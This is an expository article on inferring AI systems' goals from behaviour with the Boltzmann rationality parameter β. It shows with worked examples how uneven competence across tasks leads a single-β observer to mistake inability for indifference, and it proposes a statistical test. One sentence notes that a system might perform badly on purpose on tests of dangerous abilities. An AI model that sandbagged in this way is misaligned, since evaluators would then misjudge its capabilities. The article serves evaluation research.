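# Inferring the goals of AI systems whose competence is uneven: when one rationality parameter is not enough

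## How a goal is inferred from behaviour, and what the rationality parameter does

Goal attribution means inferring, from evidence about a system, that it is pursuing a particular goal. People constantly infer one another's goals, often from a few seconds of behaviour, and researchers in cognitive science and artificial intelligence have built algorithms that do the same. In the standard method, inverse planning, an observer lists the goals an agent might have, works out how an agent with each goal would act, and finds which goal makes the observed actions most likely. Machine learning uses a form of this method called inverse reinforcement learning, in which the goal is a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome.

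Agents make mistakes, so the method needs an account of error. Most versions describe all of an agent's errors with a single number, the rationality parameter β (beta). One number is a fair summary of an agent that is about equally reliable at everything the observer watches it do. But many AI systems perform at expert level on one task and fail at another that looks the same to a person. An observer who relies on a single β may then conclude that a system does not have a goal when it has the goal but cannot achieve it.

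### Bayes' rule for goals

In *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023) gave several dozen people puzzles like this one. A game-show player called Alice is trying to reach one of three trophies. Gold is behind two locked doors, silver is behind one, and bronze is behind none. Any key opens any door. Alice picks up one key, and the task is to infer which trophy she wants. Bronze looks unlikely because she would not need a key for it, but gold and silver are both still possible.

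Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, puts numbers on this:

P(goal | actions) = P(goal) × P(actions | goal) / P(actions)

P(goal) is the prior, the probability the observer assigns to a goal before seeing any actions. P(actions | goal) is the likelihood, the probability that an agent with that goal would take these actions. The left side is the posterior. P(actions) is the same for every goal and only makes the posteriors add up to 1.

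Suppose the observer initially thinks Alice is equally likely to want each of the three trophies. As an illustration, suppose also that she would pick up a key with probability 0.9 if she wanted gold or silver, and 0.1 if she wanted bronze. When she picks up a key, the observer multiplies each trophy's initial probability by the matching likelihood and rescales the results to sum to 1. This gives about 0.47 for gold, 0.47 for silver and 0.05 for bronze. The observer updates these probabilities in the same way after each further action.

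The 0.1 allows for the possibility that Alice wants bronze but made a mistake. An observer who assumed she plans perfectly would use zero instead, which would rule out bronze permanently, whatever she did next. The likelihood therefore depends on how well the observer thinks Alice plans as well as on the goal being considered, and an observer who misjudges her planning will also misjudge what she wants.

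### The Boltzmann model

The usual way to fill in the likelihood is the Boltzmann model, the assumption that an agent picks each action with probability proportional to exp(β × the action's value for its goal). Here exp is the exponential function, and an action's value is how well the agent can expect to do, by the lights of that goal, after taking it. Take a choice between two options, the better one worth V1 and the other V2. Then

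P(better option) = exp(β × V1) / (exp(β × V1) + exp(β × V2))

and dividing top and bottom by exp(β × V1) leaves

P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (V1 − V2)))

At β = 0, the probability of choosing the better option is one half, and it rises towards 1 as β grows. When the two options differ in value by 1, the probability is 0.62 at β = 0.5, 0.73 at β = 1 and 0.98 at β = 4.

The agent also errs less often when the difference between the options is larger. At β = 1, it errs 27% of the time when they differ by 1, but only 5% of the time when they differ by 3. Not all errors become rarer as the stakes rise. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes a variant for learning from people's judgements in which the person follows the formula 90% of the time and otherwise answers at random, however much is at stake.

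β predicts how often an agent slips, and in Bayes' rule it also determines how much each action counts as evidence. Suppose we are comparing two goals, and every choice is between one option worth 1 more under the first goal and another worth 1 more under the second. When the agent picks the first option, the likelihood of that choice is 1/(1 + exp(−β)) under the first goal and 1/(1 + exp(β)) under the second. The ratio is exp(β), so each such choice multiplies the odds on the first goal by exp(β), and each choice of the second option divides them by exp(β).

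| β | P(better option), difference of 1 | Factor by which one choice shifts the odds | Probability of the first goal after three choices in its favour, starting from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 1.6 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 2.7 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 55 | above 0.9999 |

The same three actions leave an observer who assumes a low β mildly persuaded and an otherwise identical observer who assumes a high β almost certain. A high β also makes mistakes strong evidence against the agent's true goal. At β = 4, a single wrong choice by an agent that has the first goal cuts the odds on that goal by a factor of 55.

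In the formula, β is always multiplied by a difference in value, so doubling every value and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. An estimate of β is therefore meaningful only once the observer has fixed the scale of the values. Kaufmann and colleagues note that estimating β requires a reward function known in advance, to calibrate against.

### Where the formula comes from

The Boltzmann formula is older than the field of AI that now uses it. Psychologists described choice as probabilistic from the start, as *A model of discrete choice based on reinforcement learning under short-term memory* (2019) recounts, while economists long worked mainly with expected utility theory. One way to derive the formula is to assume that a chooser perceives each option's true value plus a random error, and picks whichever option looks best at that moment. If the errors follow a particular bell-like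 curve, the Gumbel distribution, the probability of choosing each option is exactly proportional to the exponential of its true value. Economists call the result the multinomial logit model. For pairs of options it is the Bradley–Terry model, which AI developers use when they train systems on people's comparisons of two answers.

In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce started instead from the axiom that how strongly a chooser favours one option over another should not depend on what else is on offer. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) gives a modern version of the argument, which assumes that the ratio between the probabilities of two options depends only on the difference in their values. The ratio of a to b times the ratio of b to c must equal the ratio of a to c, so adding differences must multiply ratios. The only increasing functions that turn addition into multiplication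 are exponentials, and β is the one constant left undetermined. The argument needs at least three options. Pitis points out that with only two, any increasing function of the difference satisfies the axiom, so the axiom allows the formula but does not require it.

The axiom has a well-known problem with near-duplicate options. If a traveller has two equally good routes, the model gives each a probability of one half. If a near-copy of the first route is added, the two copies together get two thirds, although the traveller has gained no real alternative. *LESS is More* (2020) addresses this "duplicates problem" for robots that predict human movement, where the options are whole paths and many are near-copies. The problem does not arise when the choice is always between two distinct options.

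Other justifications start from limited ability or effort. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) considers a person who settles for results within some tolerance of the best. The distribution of choices that assumes nothing else about this person is the one with maximum entropy, which is the Boltzmann model, with β falling as the tolerance grows. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes earlier work on bounded agents in which β stands for the energy an agent can spend on finding the best action.

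The formula later became part of most methods for inferring goals. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning builds on it, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning uses it in the likelihood, and cognitive scientists use it in models of how people infer each other's goals. Pitis calls it the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning.

### Why one β per agent

None of these derivations explains why β should stay the same across tasks. The noise in perceived value, the tolerance for suboptimal choices and the effort spent examining the options can all differ from one task to the next. Pitis obtains one β for every situation because he assumes that a single choice rule applies in all of them. Using one β per agent is therefore a modelling habit, though it was reasonable for its original purposes.

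The Boltzmann formula is popular partly because it is convenient. It has a closed form, and so does its gradient, which a learning algorithm follows when it adjusts its estimate of the reward. Planning takes more computation. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, observe that an observer who needs the optimal solution for each goal would have to compute a plan for every candidate in advance, which is infeasible in all but the simplest settings. With that much computation already needed, few researchers wanted to fit extra error parameters. Many do not even fit β, and leaving it out of the formula, as is common, amounts to setting it to 1.

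A single β also often predicts people well enough on one task. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, had just over 200 people play a treasure hunt in which, at each step, they could either move or, for a smaller penalty, watch another player move. Their model gave the watched player one β, inferred that player's goal by Bayes' rule, and predicted how long people would keep watching. Across the game's levels, its predictions correlated with people's behaviour at 0.83, about as well as one half of the participants agreed with the other half (0.80). This is a good result for a narrow case, because the watched player was a computer-controlled expert that knew where everything was, in one kind of maze. Its ability hardly varied, so a single β left out little.

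Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had already objected that many human failures are not well modelled as random slips. In one of their examples, an agent uses its only key on the door nearest the gem it wants, then gets stuck because it did not plan far enough ahead. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) likewise argues that inferring what people value requires richer models of their limits. The simple model remained useful for many practical purposes despite these objections, partly because a somewhat wrong β can be harmless.

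### Competence and jaggedness

Competence is how well a system can do a task when it is trying to do it. A test score therefore measures competence only if the system was trying. For most tests nobody doubts that it was, but an observer who is inferring the system's goal cannot assume this.

Jaggedness is uneven competence across tasks, including tasks that look alike to people. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy popularised the idea with the phrase "jagged intelligence". *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) describes systems that answer one prompt superbly, then give a confident but wrong answer to the next, which is worded slightly differently. It also cites a field experiment in which AI help improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that appeared similar.

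Telling the time is an everyday example of uneven competence. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on a test of reading analogue clocks got about half of them right, compared with 90% for people. The two results may come from different models, and newer models may read clocks better, but this pattern would be hard to predict from human abilities. *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks*, a blog post, reports that competence is uneven even within clock reading. Models read a pointer almost perfectly when its tip reaches the labels on the dial, but much worse when the tip stops short, as an hour hand's does, although for people both are the same skill.

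Models that perform well on average can also fail on particular inputs when the correct answer is known exactly. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) trained small neural networks to predict the next step of an artificial game whose true probabilities he could compute. Their average error on ordinary sequences was close to zero, but on some sequences he constructed, the same networks misplaced up to a quarter of the probability. He leaves open whether large systems fail for the same reasons.

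A person's skill at one task is a decent guide to their skill at similar tasks, which is much of why a single β works acceptably for people. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that intuitions of this kind about how AI behaviour carries over between tasks are "dramatically off the mark". An observer can respond by letting competence vary, but must then decide how finely. A domain is a group of tasks treated as sharing one level of competence, and an input is a single task instance, prompt or state in which the system acts. For example, reading dials might be one domain, or two if pointer length affects competence, and each picture of a dial is an input.

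### A system with two domains

In an invented example, a system faces 40 choices between two options, 20 in domain A and 20 in domain B. In every choice, one option is worth exactly 1 more than the other under the goal its developers intended. The system picks the better option in all 20 choices in domain A and in 12 of the 20 in domain B.

The record in A is hard to explain by luck, since a fair coin would produce it about once in a million attempts. Luck could easily explain the record in B, because a coin gets 12 or more out of 20 about one time in four. The system may have the developers' goal in both settings but be bad at B, or it may have little preference about what happens in B. It may also be competently pursuing another goal in B that happens to favour the same option as the developers' goal in 12 of the 20 cases.

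The Boltzmann formula alone cannot distinguish inability from indifference. A system with β = 0.4 and the full value difference of 1 picks the right option 60% of the time, as does a system with β = 4 and a value difference of only 0.1.

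## What goes wrong when one parameter covers uneven competence

A wrong β can be harmless if it is wrong by the same factor on every task. An observer who assumes β = 1 for a system whose real β is 2 will infer values twice as large as the true ones, but whatever the system prefers most will still rank highest. If the real β is 4 on some tasks and 0.5 on others, any single β will be wrong by different factors on different tasks, and the observer will mistake differences in skill for differences in preference.

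### A β that is wrong by the same factor everywhere

Researchers routinely rely on the harmless case. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most current Bayesian methods require their designers to specify β. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) follows the convention of fixing it at 1. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) inferred what language-model agents value from their actions, then repeated the analysis with several settings of β. The scale of the inferred values changed but the main finding did not, so the paper kept β = 1. A check like this changes β for every task at once, so it cannot show whether the agents needed a different β for different tasks.

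Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved exactly how far this tolerance goes. They consider an algorithm that assumes one rule for how goals produce behaviour, applied to an agent that follows a different rule. The algorithm infers a reward function that would have produced the observed behaviour if the assumed rule were correct. They then ask whether this reward function is close enough to the agent's true one.

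Behaviour here means a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state. Skalse and Abate use two standards for how close the inferred reward must be to the true one. The weaker standard requires the two rewards to have the same optimal policies, so an agent that maximised the inferred reward would also maximise the true one. The stronger standard requires them to rank all policies in the same order, including the imperfect ones. Only the stronger standard ensures that the two rewards agree on trade-offs. For example, two people can agree that the ideal holiday has good food and good weather, but disagree about whether to put up with rain for the sake of the food.

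Skalse and Abate show that two rewards order all policies the same way exactly when some combination of three changes turns one into the other:

- Multiplying every reward by the same positive number.
- Moving reward between the possible results of an action, as long as the action's average reward stays the same.
- Potential shaping, which gives each state a number, then adds the (discounted) number of the state the agent enters and subtracts that of the state it leaves. Over a whole run these additions cancel, except for the starting state's number, which no policy can affect.

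Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a wrong constant β produces only the first of these changes. The Boltzmann model therefore meets the stronger standard however wrong β is, provided the agent follows the Boltzmann formula with the same positive β in every state. That β may even depend on the goal, so the result still holds if an agent pursues one reward less rationally than another. Because the theorem is an "if and only if", no other departure from the assumed model is safe by this standard.

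### What survives when β varies by state

The weaker standard is much easier to meet. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann model will recover the right optimal policies if and only if the agent takes every action with positive probability and, in every state, takes the best actions most often. The agent need not follow the Boltzmann formula.

A β that varies from state to state passes this test as long as it is positive everywhere. Even a low β makes the best action slightly more likely than any other. With enough data, an observer who assumes β = 1 will therefore correctly infer that a system with β = 0.5 in some domain prefers success there.

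The test fails at β = 0, because all actions are then equally likely and the observer infers that they are equally good. It also fails if the system gives one particular wrong answer more often than the right one. Suppose a system answers some kind of question correctly 35% of the time and gives the same wrong answer 40% of the time. Its accuracy may be well above chance, but the observer will conclude that it prefers the wrong answer.

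The stronger standard rules out a varying β because the theorem requires the same β in every state. If β varies, the ordering is not guaranteed, though it may happen to hold for particular rewards, for instance when all actions are equally good in the states where β is unusual.

The reason both results hold becomes clearer if we look at a policy's shortfall, the amount by which it earns less than an optimal policy. The shortfall is a sum over states:

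true shortfall = sum of (visits to the state) × (average value lost per visit)

The value lost is the difference between the best action in that state and the action the policy takes. If the observer assumes β = 1 and the real β is β(s) in state s, each inferred loss is β(s) times the true one:

inferred shortfall = sum of (visits to the state) × β(s) × (average value lost per visit)

A policy with no shortfall still has none after this reweighting, so the optimal policies stay optimal. If β(s) is the same in every state, it multiplies every policy's shortfall by the same factor, and the ranking of policies doesn't change. If β(s) varies, the observer gives too much weight to losses where the system is competent and too little to losses where it is not.

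This can reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose success is worth 1 in both domain A and domain B, and β is 4 in A and 0.5 in B. The first policy is right 90% of the time in A and 60% in B, while the second is right 80% of the time in A and always right in B. Over one choice in each domain, their true shortfalls are 0.5 and 0.2, so the second policy is better. But if β is assumed to be 1 in both domains, success appears to be worth 4 in A and 0.5 in B. The inferred shortfalls are then 0.6 and 0.8, which ranks the first policy higher.

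### The conditions on these results

The theorems describe what an algorithm would infer from infinite data. They also assume that there are finitely many states and actions, that every state is reachable, and that the environment is fixed and the observer knows how it works. They require the agent to take every action with positive probability, but this matters less, because most sensible algorithms would treat an unobserved action as rare rather than impossible.

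The assumption of infinite data matters most where competence is low. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no standards with a distance between rewards, which is 0 when they order policies the same way and at most 1. A wrong constant β still gives a distance of 0. But the paper also proves that a very small error in the observed policy can produce an inferred reward at almost the maximum distance from the true one when any reward function is possible. This applies to any model in which behaviour changes continuously with reward, including the Boltzmann model.

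This can happen when an agent is nearly indifferent. An agent that barely prefers the left option and one that barely prefers the right both choose each option about half the time. The invented system's record in domain B has this problem, since random choices could easily have produced it. The theorem about optimal policies guarantees the right preference in B with enough data, but 20 choices may be far too few.

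The fixed environment is an equally serious restriction. An observer who is wrong about what actions lead to, or about how heavily the agent discounts later rewards, may not recover even the optimal policies. In their 2024 work on distances, Skalse and Abate show that any error in the discount rate, however small, can put the inferred reward at a distance of 0.5 from the true one, which they describe as nearly orthogonal. Their 2023 paper had presumed that a nearly correct discount rate would give a nearly correct reward.

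Even an observer with a perfect model of the agent cannot guarantee that an inferred reward will carry over to an environment with different dynamics, because many rewards that fit the same behaviour in the old environment lead to different behaviour in the new one. The reward is guaranteed to carry over only if nothing changes except where the agent starts. Knowing in advance that the goal belongs to some narrow class can help. For instance, if only a single transition between states carries reward, the discount rate no longer affects which policies are optimal.

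Discounting does not affect the 40 choices in the running example, because each is a separate one-step choice. But β can still cause plenty of problems in this example.

### An eightfold difference in caring

Suppose the invented system values success equally in both domains, so that the right option is always worth 1 more than the wrong one, and that its β is 4 in A and 0.5 in B. The Boltzmann formula gives success rates of 98% and 62%, or about 19.6 and 12.4 right answers out of 20, which is close to the actual record of 20 and 12.

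An observer who sees enough choices will learn these rates accurately. The observer then infers the value difference by dividing the log odds of success by β. The log odds are 4 in A and 0.5 in B. If the observer assumes that β is 1, these are also the inferred value differences, so the system seems to care eight times as much about A as about B.

Choosing a better single β does not help, because the ratio between the inferred differences is always 8. They are 2 and 0.25 with β = 2, and 1 and 0.125 with β = 4. The actual record of 20 and 12 successes is too short to give a finite estimate for A, since a larger value difference always fits a perfect score better. A common remedy is to add one imaginary success and one failure to each domain, which gives differences of 3.0 and 0.37 at β = 1, again a ratio of about 8.

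The observer would still be right that the system prefers success to failure in both domains, as the theorem about optimal policies guarantees. But anyone who used the inferred values to predict a trade-off would expect the system to give up seven successes in B to gain one in A, when it would actually refuse to give up two.

With β = 4 for A and β = 0.5 for B, the observer would infer a difference of 1 in both domains, and the distortion would disappear. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) proposes this kind of model, with β as a function of the state. But the observer needs other evidence to set the two values, because it cannot distinguish low competence from weak preference using the choices alone.

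### Two goals and forty choices

Often the observer wants to know whether the system has a particular goal at all. Suppose there are two hypotheses:

- H1: the system wants success in both domains, and success is worth 1 in each.
- H2: the system wants success in A, where it is worth 1, and is indifferent in B.

Suppose also that the hypotheses are equally likely at the start. The observer compares how probable the record of 20 out of 20 in A and 12 out of 20 in B is under each hypothesis.

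Suppose first that the observer, having seen how well the system does in A, assumes β = 4 everywhere. Both hypotheses give the choices in A the same probability, so those choices don't affect the comparison. In B, H2 gives each choice a probability of 0.5, while H1 gives each success 0.982 and each failure 0.018. A success therefore multiplies the odds on H1 by 0.982/0.5, or 1.96, and a failure divides them by about 28.

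The twelve successes multiply the odds against H2 by about 3,300, and the eight failures divide them by about 360 billion, which leaves odds of about 10⁸ to 1 in favour of H2. The observer is therefore almost certain that the system does not care about B, although it cares about A and B equally.

The failures account for nearly all of this effect. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues prove in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) that after a mistake, the likelihood of the agent's true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. For a mistake that lowers reward by 1, the likelihood is at most exp(−β). At β = 4, eight such mistakes cap the probability of the record in B under H1 at exp(−32), or about 1 in 80 trillion. Coin-flipping would produce the same choices about once in a million tries.

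More data would make the error worse. If the system's real success rate in B is 62%, each further choice in B multiplies the odds on H2 by about 2.3 on average. At β = 4, the observer would favour H1 only if the system got at least 17 of 20 choices right in B.

This is consistent with the theorem that a varying β preserves the optimal policies, because the theorem lets the observer choose any reward function. With that freedom, the observer would infer a value difference of 0.125 in B, which is small but positive. Here the observer must choose between 1 and 0, and 0 fits better. Skalse and Abate's results require that some available reward could have produced the observed behaviour under the assumed model, and neither H1 nor H2 could. Goal attribution often means choosing from a short list of goals, so this requirement will often fail. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement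 Learning* (2026) has a similar condition. It treats a wrong β as a rescaled reward, which must not exceed the algorithm's size limit.

### Fitting β does not solve the problem

A more careful observer might estimate β from the data, separately under each hypothesis, while still using one β for both domains.

Under H1, the system was trying to succeed in all 40 choices and did so in 32, a rate of 80%. The best-fitting β is the logarithm of 0.8/0.2, or 1.39. The log-likelihood, which is the natural logarithm of the probability of the record, is

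32 × ln(0.8) + 8 × ln(0.2) = −20.0

Under H2, β affects only the choices in A, where the system was always right, so the log-likelihood of those choices approaches 0 as β grows without limit. The 20 coin-flips in B contribute 20 × ln(0.5), which makes the total −13.9. The difference is 6.15, so the odds are still about 470 to 1 (exp(6.15)) for H2.

Most of the evidence for H2 comes from domain A, where the two hypotheses agree about what the system wants. To fit the failures in B, H1 needs a β that predicts an 80% success rate in A as well. A system with that success rate gets 20 out of 20 only about once in 87 attempts, so the record in A favours H2 by a factor of 87. The choices in B add a factor of only about 5. The system's perfect record in A therefore counts heavily against its wanting success in B, only because H1 must fit both records with the same β.

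An observer could also average over possible values of β instead of picking the best one. If a system that is trying is assumed beforehand to be equally likely to have any success rate between 50% and 100%, the odds still favor H2 by about 140 to 1.

### With the right β in each domain

Finally, let the observer use the correct values, β = 4 in A and β = 0.5 in B. The choices in A again drop out. In B, H1 now gives each success a probability of 0.62 and each failure 0.38. The log-likelihood of the record in B is

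12 × ln(0.622) + 8 × ln(0.378) = −13.5

compared with −13.9 under H2. The difference is 0.38, which gives odds of about 1.5 to 1 for H1.

| β the observer assumes | Log-likelihood of H1 | Log-likelihood of H2 | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 in both domains | −32.7 | −14.2 | about 10⁸ to 1 for H2 |
| One β, fitted under each hypothesis | −20.0 | −13.9 | about 470 to 1 for H2 |
| 1 in both domains | −20.5 | −20.1 | about 1.5 to 1 for H2 |
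| 4 in A, 0.5 in B | −13.8 | −14.2 | about 1.5 to 1 for H1 |

The default of β = 1 does little harm here because it is not far above the true value in B. This agrees with simulations by Ghosal and colleagues of people giving feedback to a robot in small grid worlds, in which overestimating β damaged the inferred rewards much more than underestimating it. They also prove that if an agent never errs, its true reward remains among the best-fitting ones whatever β the observer assumes. A low β mostly makes the observer slower to reach a conclusion. In domain A, for example, an observer who uses β = 1 still gets odds of about 2,000 to 1 that the system wants success rather than being indifferent, compared with about 730,000 to 1 at β = 4. But a low β cannot correct the eightfold distortion, and β = 1 describes A poorly, since a system with that value would get a perfect score there only about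 once in 500 attempts.

The correct β values remove the false conclusion but leave only weak evidence for H1. Odds of 1.5 to 1 raise its probability from 50% to 59%. No other value of β in B would give much stronger evidence, since even the one that fits the record best gives odds of only 1.5 to 1.

The evidence is just as weak against the possibility that the system is competently pursuing some other goal in B. Suppose the observer has no idea what that goal is, and so considers it equally likely to favour either option in each choice. Averaged over the possible goals, the probability of each choice is 0.5, the same as under indifference. The record therefore favours H1 over an unknown goal by the same 1.5 to 1.

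More choices in B would eventually show which hypothesis is right, but slowly. If H1 is true and the observer knows that β is 0.5 in B, it takes about 150 choices on average to reach odds of 100 to 1 in favor of H1. At β = 4 it would take about eight.

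## Testing whether one parameter fits the system

If we already know what a system is trying to do, we can measure its competence directly and check whether one β describes it. The procedure is an ordinary comparison of two statistical models:

1. Choose tasks where nobody disputes the goal.
2. Pair tasks that look alike to people, and record how often the system succeeds at each.
3. Fit one β to all the results together.
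4. Fit a separate β to each task.
5. Check whether the separate values fit better by more than luck would explain.

### Choosing and pairing the tasks

The system's goal must not be in dispute, because otherwise the test would count indifference to the task as low competence. A logic puzzle with one right answer and a clear instruction to solve it is a good choice. A test of a dangerous ability is a worse one, because a system could have a reason to do badly on purpose.

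Pairing similar tasks helps for the same reason. A system could easily care more about mathematics than about poetry, but it is much harder to imagine one that cares about the order of people in a queue when the problem says "front" and "behind" but not when it says "left" and "right". Similar pairs also reveal the gaps in competence that an observer is least likely to expect. Gans describes AI's imperfections as often local and opaque, which means an observer can't find the weak spots just by looking at the tasks.

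The number of options also matters. If one of K options is right and the others are equally wrong, the Boltzmann formula gives a success rate p of exp(β) / (exp(β) + K − 1), taking success to be worth 1. Solving for β gives

β = ln(p / (1 − p)) + ln(K − 1)

A success rate of 60% therefore means a β of 0.4 when there are two options, but 1.5 when there are four.

### The test on the forty choices

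Suppose we know that the invented system wants success in both domains, as H1 assumes. The best single β is 1.39, with a log-likelihood of −20.0. Fitting a separate β to each domain gives 0.41 in B and raises the log-likelihood to −13.5, an improvement of about 6.6.

Some improvement is inevitable, because the model with two values includes the model with one as a special case. The likelihood-ratio test allows for this by doubling the improvement, which gives about 13 here, and comparing the result with the values chance would produce if one β were correct. Those values follow a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each extra parameter, so one here. Chance would produce a value above 3.8 about one time in 20, and a value above 13 about three times in 10,000.

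That last figure overstates the evidence. The chi-squared distribution is only an approximation, and it relies on the estimates lying well inside their possible range, but a score of 20 out of 20 puts the estimate for A at infinity. With so few choices it is better to count directly, as Fisher's exact test does. If one β applied everywhere, the eight failures would be equally likely to be any eight of the 40 choices, and the chance of all eight falling in the same domain would be about 1 in 300. This is still good evidence against a single β, but about ten times weaker than the chi-squared result.

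A perfect score is also weak evidence of how large β is in A. A β below about 1.8 would produce a perfect score less than 5% of the time, but the record is not enough to tell whether β is 4 or 40.

A small improvement does not show that one β is right. If the scores had been 18 and 14 instead of 20 and 12, the best separate values would be 2.2 and 0.85, but the doubled improvement would be only 2.6. If both domains shared one β, chance would produce an improvement at least that large about one time in nine. With 20 choices per domain, the test can easily miss a two- or threefold difference in β.

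### The danger of testing many groupings

An observer could also group the 40 choices by length, topic or time of day, and some groupings will look uneven by luck. Someone who tries 20 unrelated groupings, each with a one-in-20 chance of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Choosing the grouping after seeing the failures is even worse. An observer who put the eight failures in their own group and called them the hard choices would get a doubled improvement of 29 even if the system's slips were random.

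The safest remedy is to choose the groupings before seeing the results, or to find them in one half of the data and test them on the other. Another is to require stronger evidence when more groupings are tried. Holm's method, for example, requires the least probable of 20 results to have a probability below 1 in 400. The 1-in-300 result for A and B would not pass if the observer had tried 20 groupings.

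A third option is to shuffle the labels. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, sorted rewordings of benchmark problems into four kinds and found that some kinds broke more correct answers than others. They then shuffled the labels among each problem's own rewordings 2,000 times, and the differences under the real labels were larger than in any shuffle. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the test does not show that the four kinds were the right ones. They acknowledge that sorting the same rewordings differently would change the figures.

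### The jaggedness profile and index

Another way to describe uneven competence is to compare a system with people. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) measures how far the system's score on each task is above or below the human average, in standard deviations of human scores. The paper clips each of these z-scores at a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that one result far above human level doesn't outweigh the others. The set of clipped z-scores is the system's jaggedness profile, and their standard deviation is its jaggedness index.

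Morris and colleagues illustrate this with AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.

| System | z-score, mathematics | z-score, visual puzzles | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, the index is half the gap between a system's two z-scores. It fell mostly because the newer model's score on the visual puzzles rose from 41% to 75%. The example only shows how the method works, because two tasks are far too few to measure how jagged either system is. The z-scores for the two tasks also compare the systems with different groups of people, since those who enter mathematics competitions are unusually good at mathematics.

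The index measures difference from people, so it is not a test of whether one β fits. If people also found domain A easy and domain B hard, the invented system could have an index near 0 while needing two very different values of β. Conversely, a system with perfect marks on both of the tests above would have z-scores of 2.5 and 1.6 and an index of 0.47, although a single very large β would describe it well. The index also does not account for the number of trials, so it cannot separate real unevenness from luck.

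### Small changes in wording and format

Closely matched tasks provide more direct evidence. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) generated problems with statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked a yes-or-no question about the people at the two ends of the line. They then replaced "front" and "behind" with "left" and "right" without changing the underlying orders. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 93.1% to 70.9%, while Qwen3.5-27B's rose from 81.4% to 86.2%.

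Each of these figures covers 1,800 questions, so we can apply the test to them. GPT-4.1's best-fitting β is 2.6 for front and behind but 0.9 for left and right, and fitting them separately gives a doubled improvement in log-likelihood of roughly 320. That is large enough to reject a single β after any reasonable correction for the number of comparisons. Even separate values don't capture GPT-4.1's bias toward "yes", which it answered to 78% of the left/right questions when it was correct for only half of them.

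Similar averages can also hide unevenness. GPT-5-mini got 70% of the front/behind problems right in their original form and 72% in an equivalent form that replaced some statements with their converses ("Bob is behind Amy"). A separate β for each form would therefore add almost nothing. But if every problem had the same chance of success, the model would get exactly one of the two forms right on about 41% of problems. The actual figure was 33%, so the failures must cluster on particular problems. Problem length probably explains some of the clustering, since the problems ranged from 4 names to 1,024. Detecting this kind of clustering requires predicting success on individual inputs, because comparing tasks cannot reveal it.

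Rewording a question also changes models' answers more than repeating it does. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, gave four models seven wordings of each question and sampled five answers to each wording. If the models only made random slips at a constant rate, two answers to different wordings would disagree no more often than two answers to the same wording. They disagreed more often in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Qwen-3 8B's answers differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording stayed the same and 17.2% of the time when it changed. In 97–98% of the cases they examined, human annotators agreed with the automated checks that the wordings were equivalent. None of the four models is among today's strongest, so the size of the effect may differ for those.

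The largest drops in accuracy under rewording are weaker evidence against a single β than they look. Thakur and colleagues found that Phi-4 solved 93.4% of a set of school mathematics problems as originally worded, but only 38.2% in every wording, including the original. Across their benchmarks, problems had at least a dozen rewordings on average. A system that erred at random on 6.6% of attempts would solve only about 41% of problems 13 times in a row, so a single β could explain most of this drop.

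Their comparison of different rewordings is more informative. The eight models lost 48.9% of their correct answers when problems were broken into a series of smaller questions, but 11.7% when whitespace was added. If the models were making random slips at a constant rate, these shares would be about equal. However, only language models checked that the rewordings preserved the answer, and some of the broken-up problems may be missing a fact needed to solve them.

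Leading wording also changes performance. In *FramingQA* (2026), models got 55–62% of neutral multiple-choice questions right, but 70–90% when the wording favoured the correct answer. Pairs of neutral and leading questions are less useful for the test because the leading version contains a hint.

Grouping tasks by the human ability they are meant to measure doesn't remove the problem either. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 46 tasks about other people's thoughts and feelings. Two of these tasks concern what other people want. The models averaged about 95% on one, Multiple Desires, and about 60% on the other, the Yummy-yucky Task. Each question has four options, so these averages correspond to β values of about 4.0 and 1.5. One older model, Llama-2-7B, scored below 20% on the Yummy-yucky Task. Random guessing would score 25%, so no positive β can explain that result.

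Not every comparison finds a gap. A grid-world study of the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, for instance, found no difference between tasks of matched difficulty.

### The software around the model

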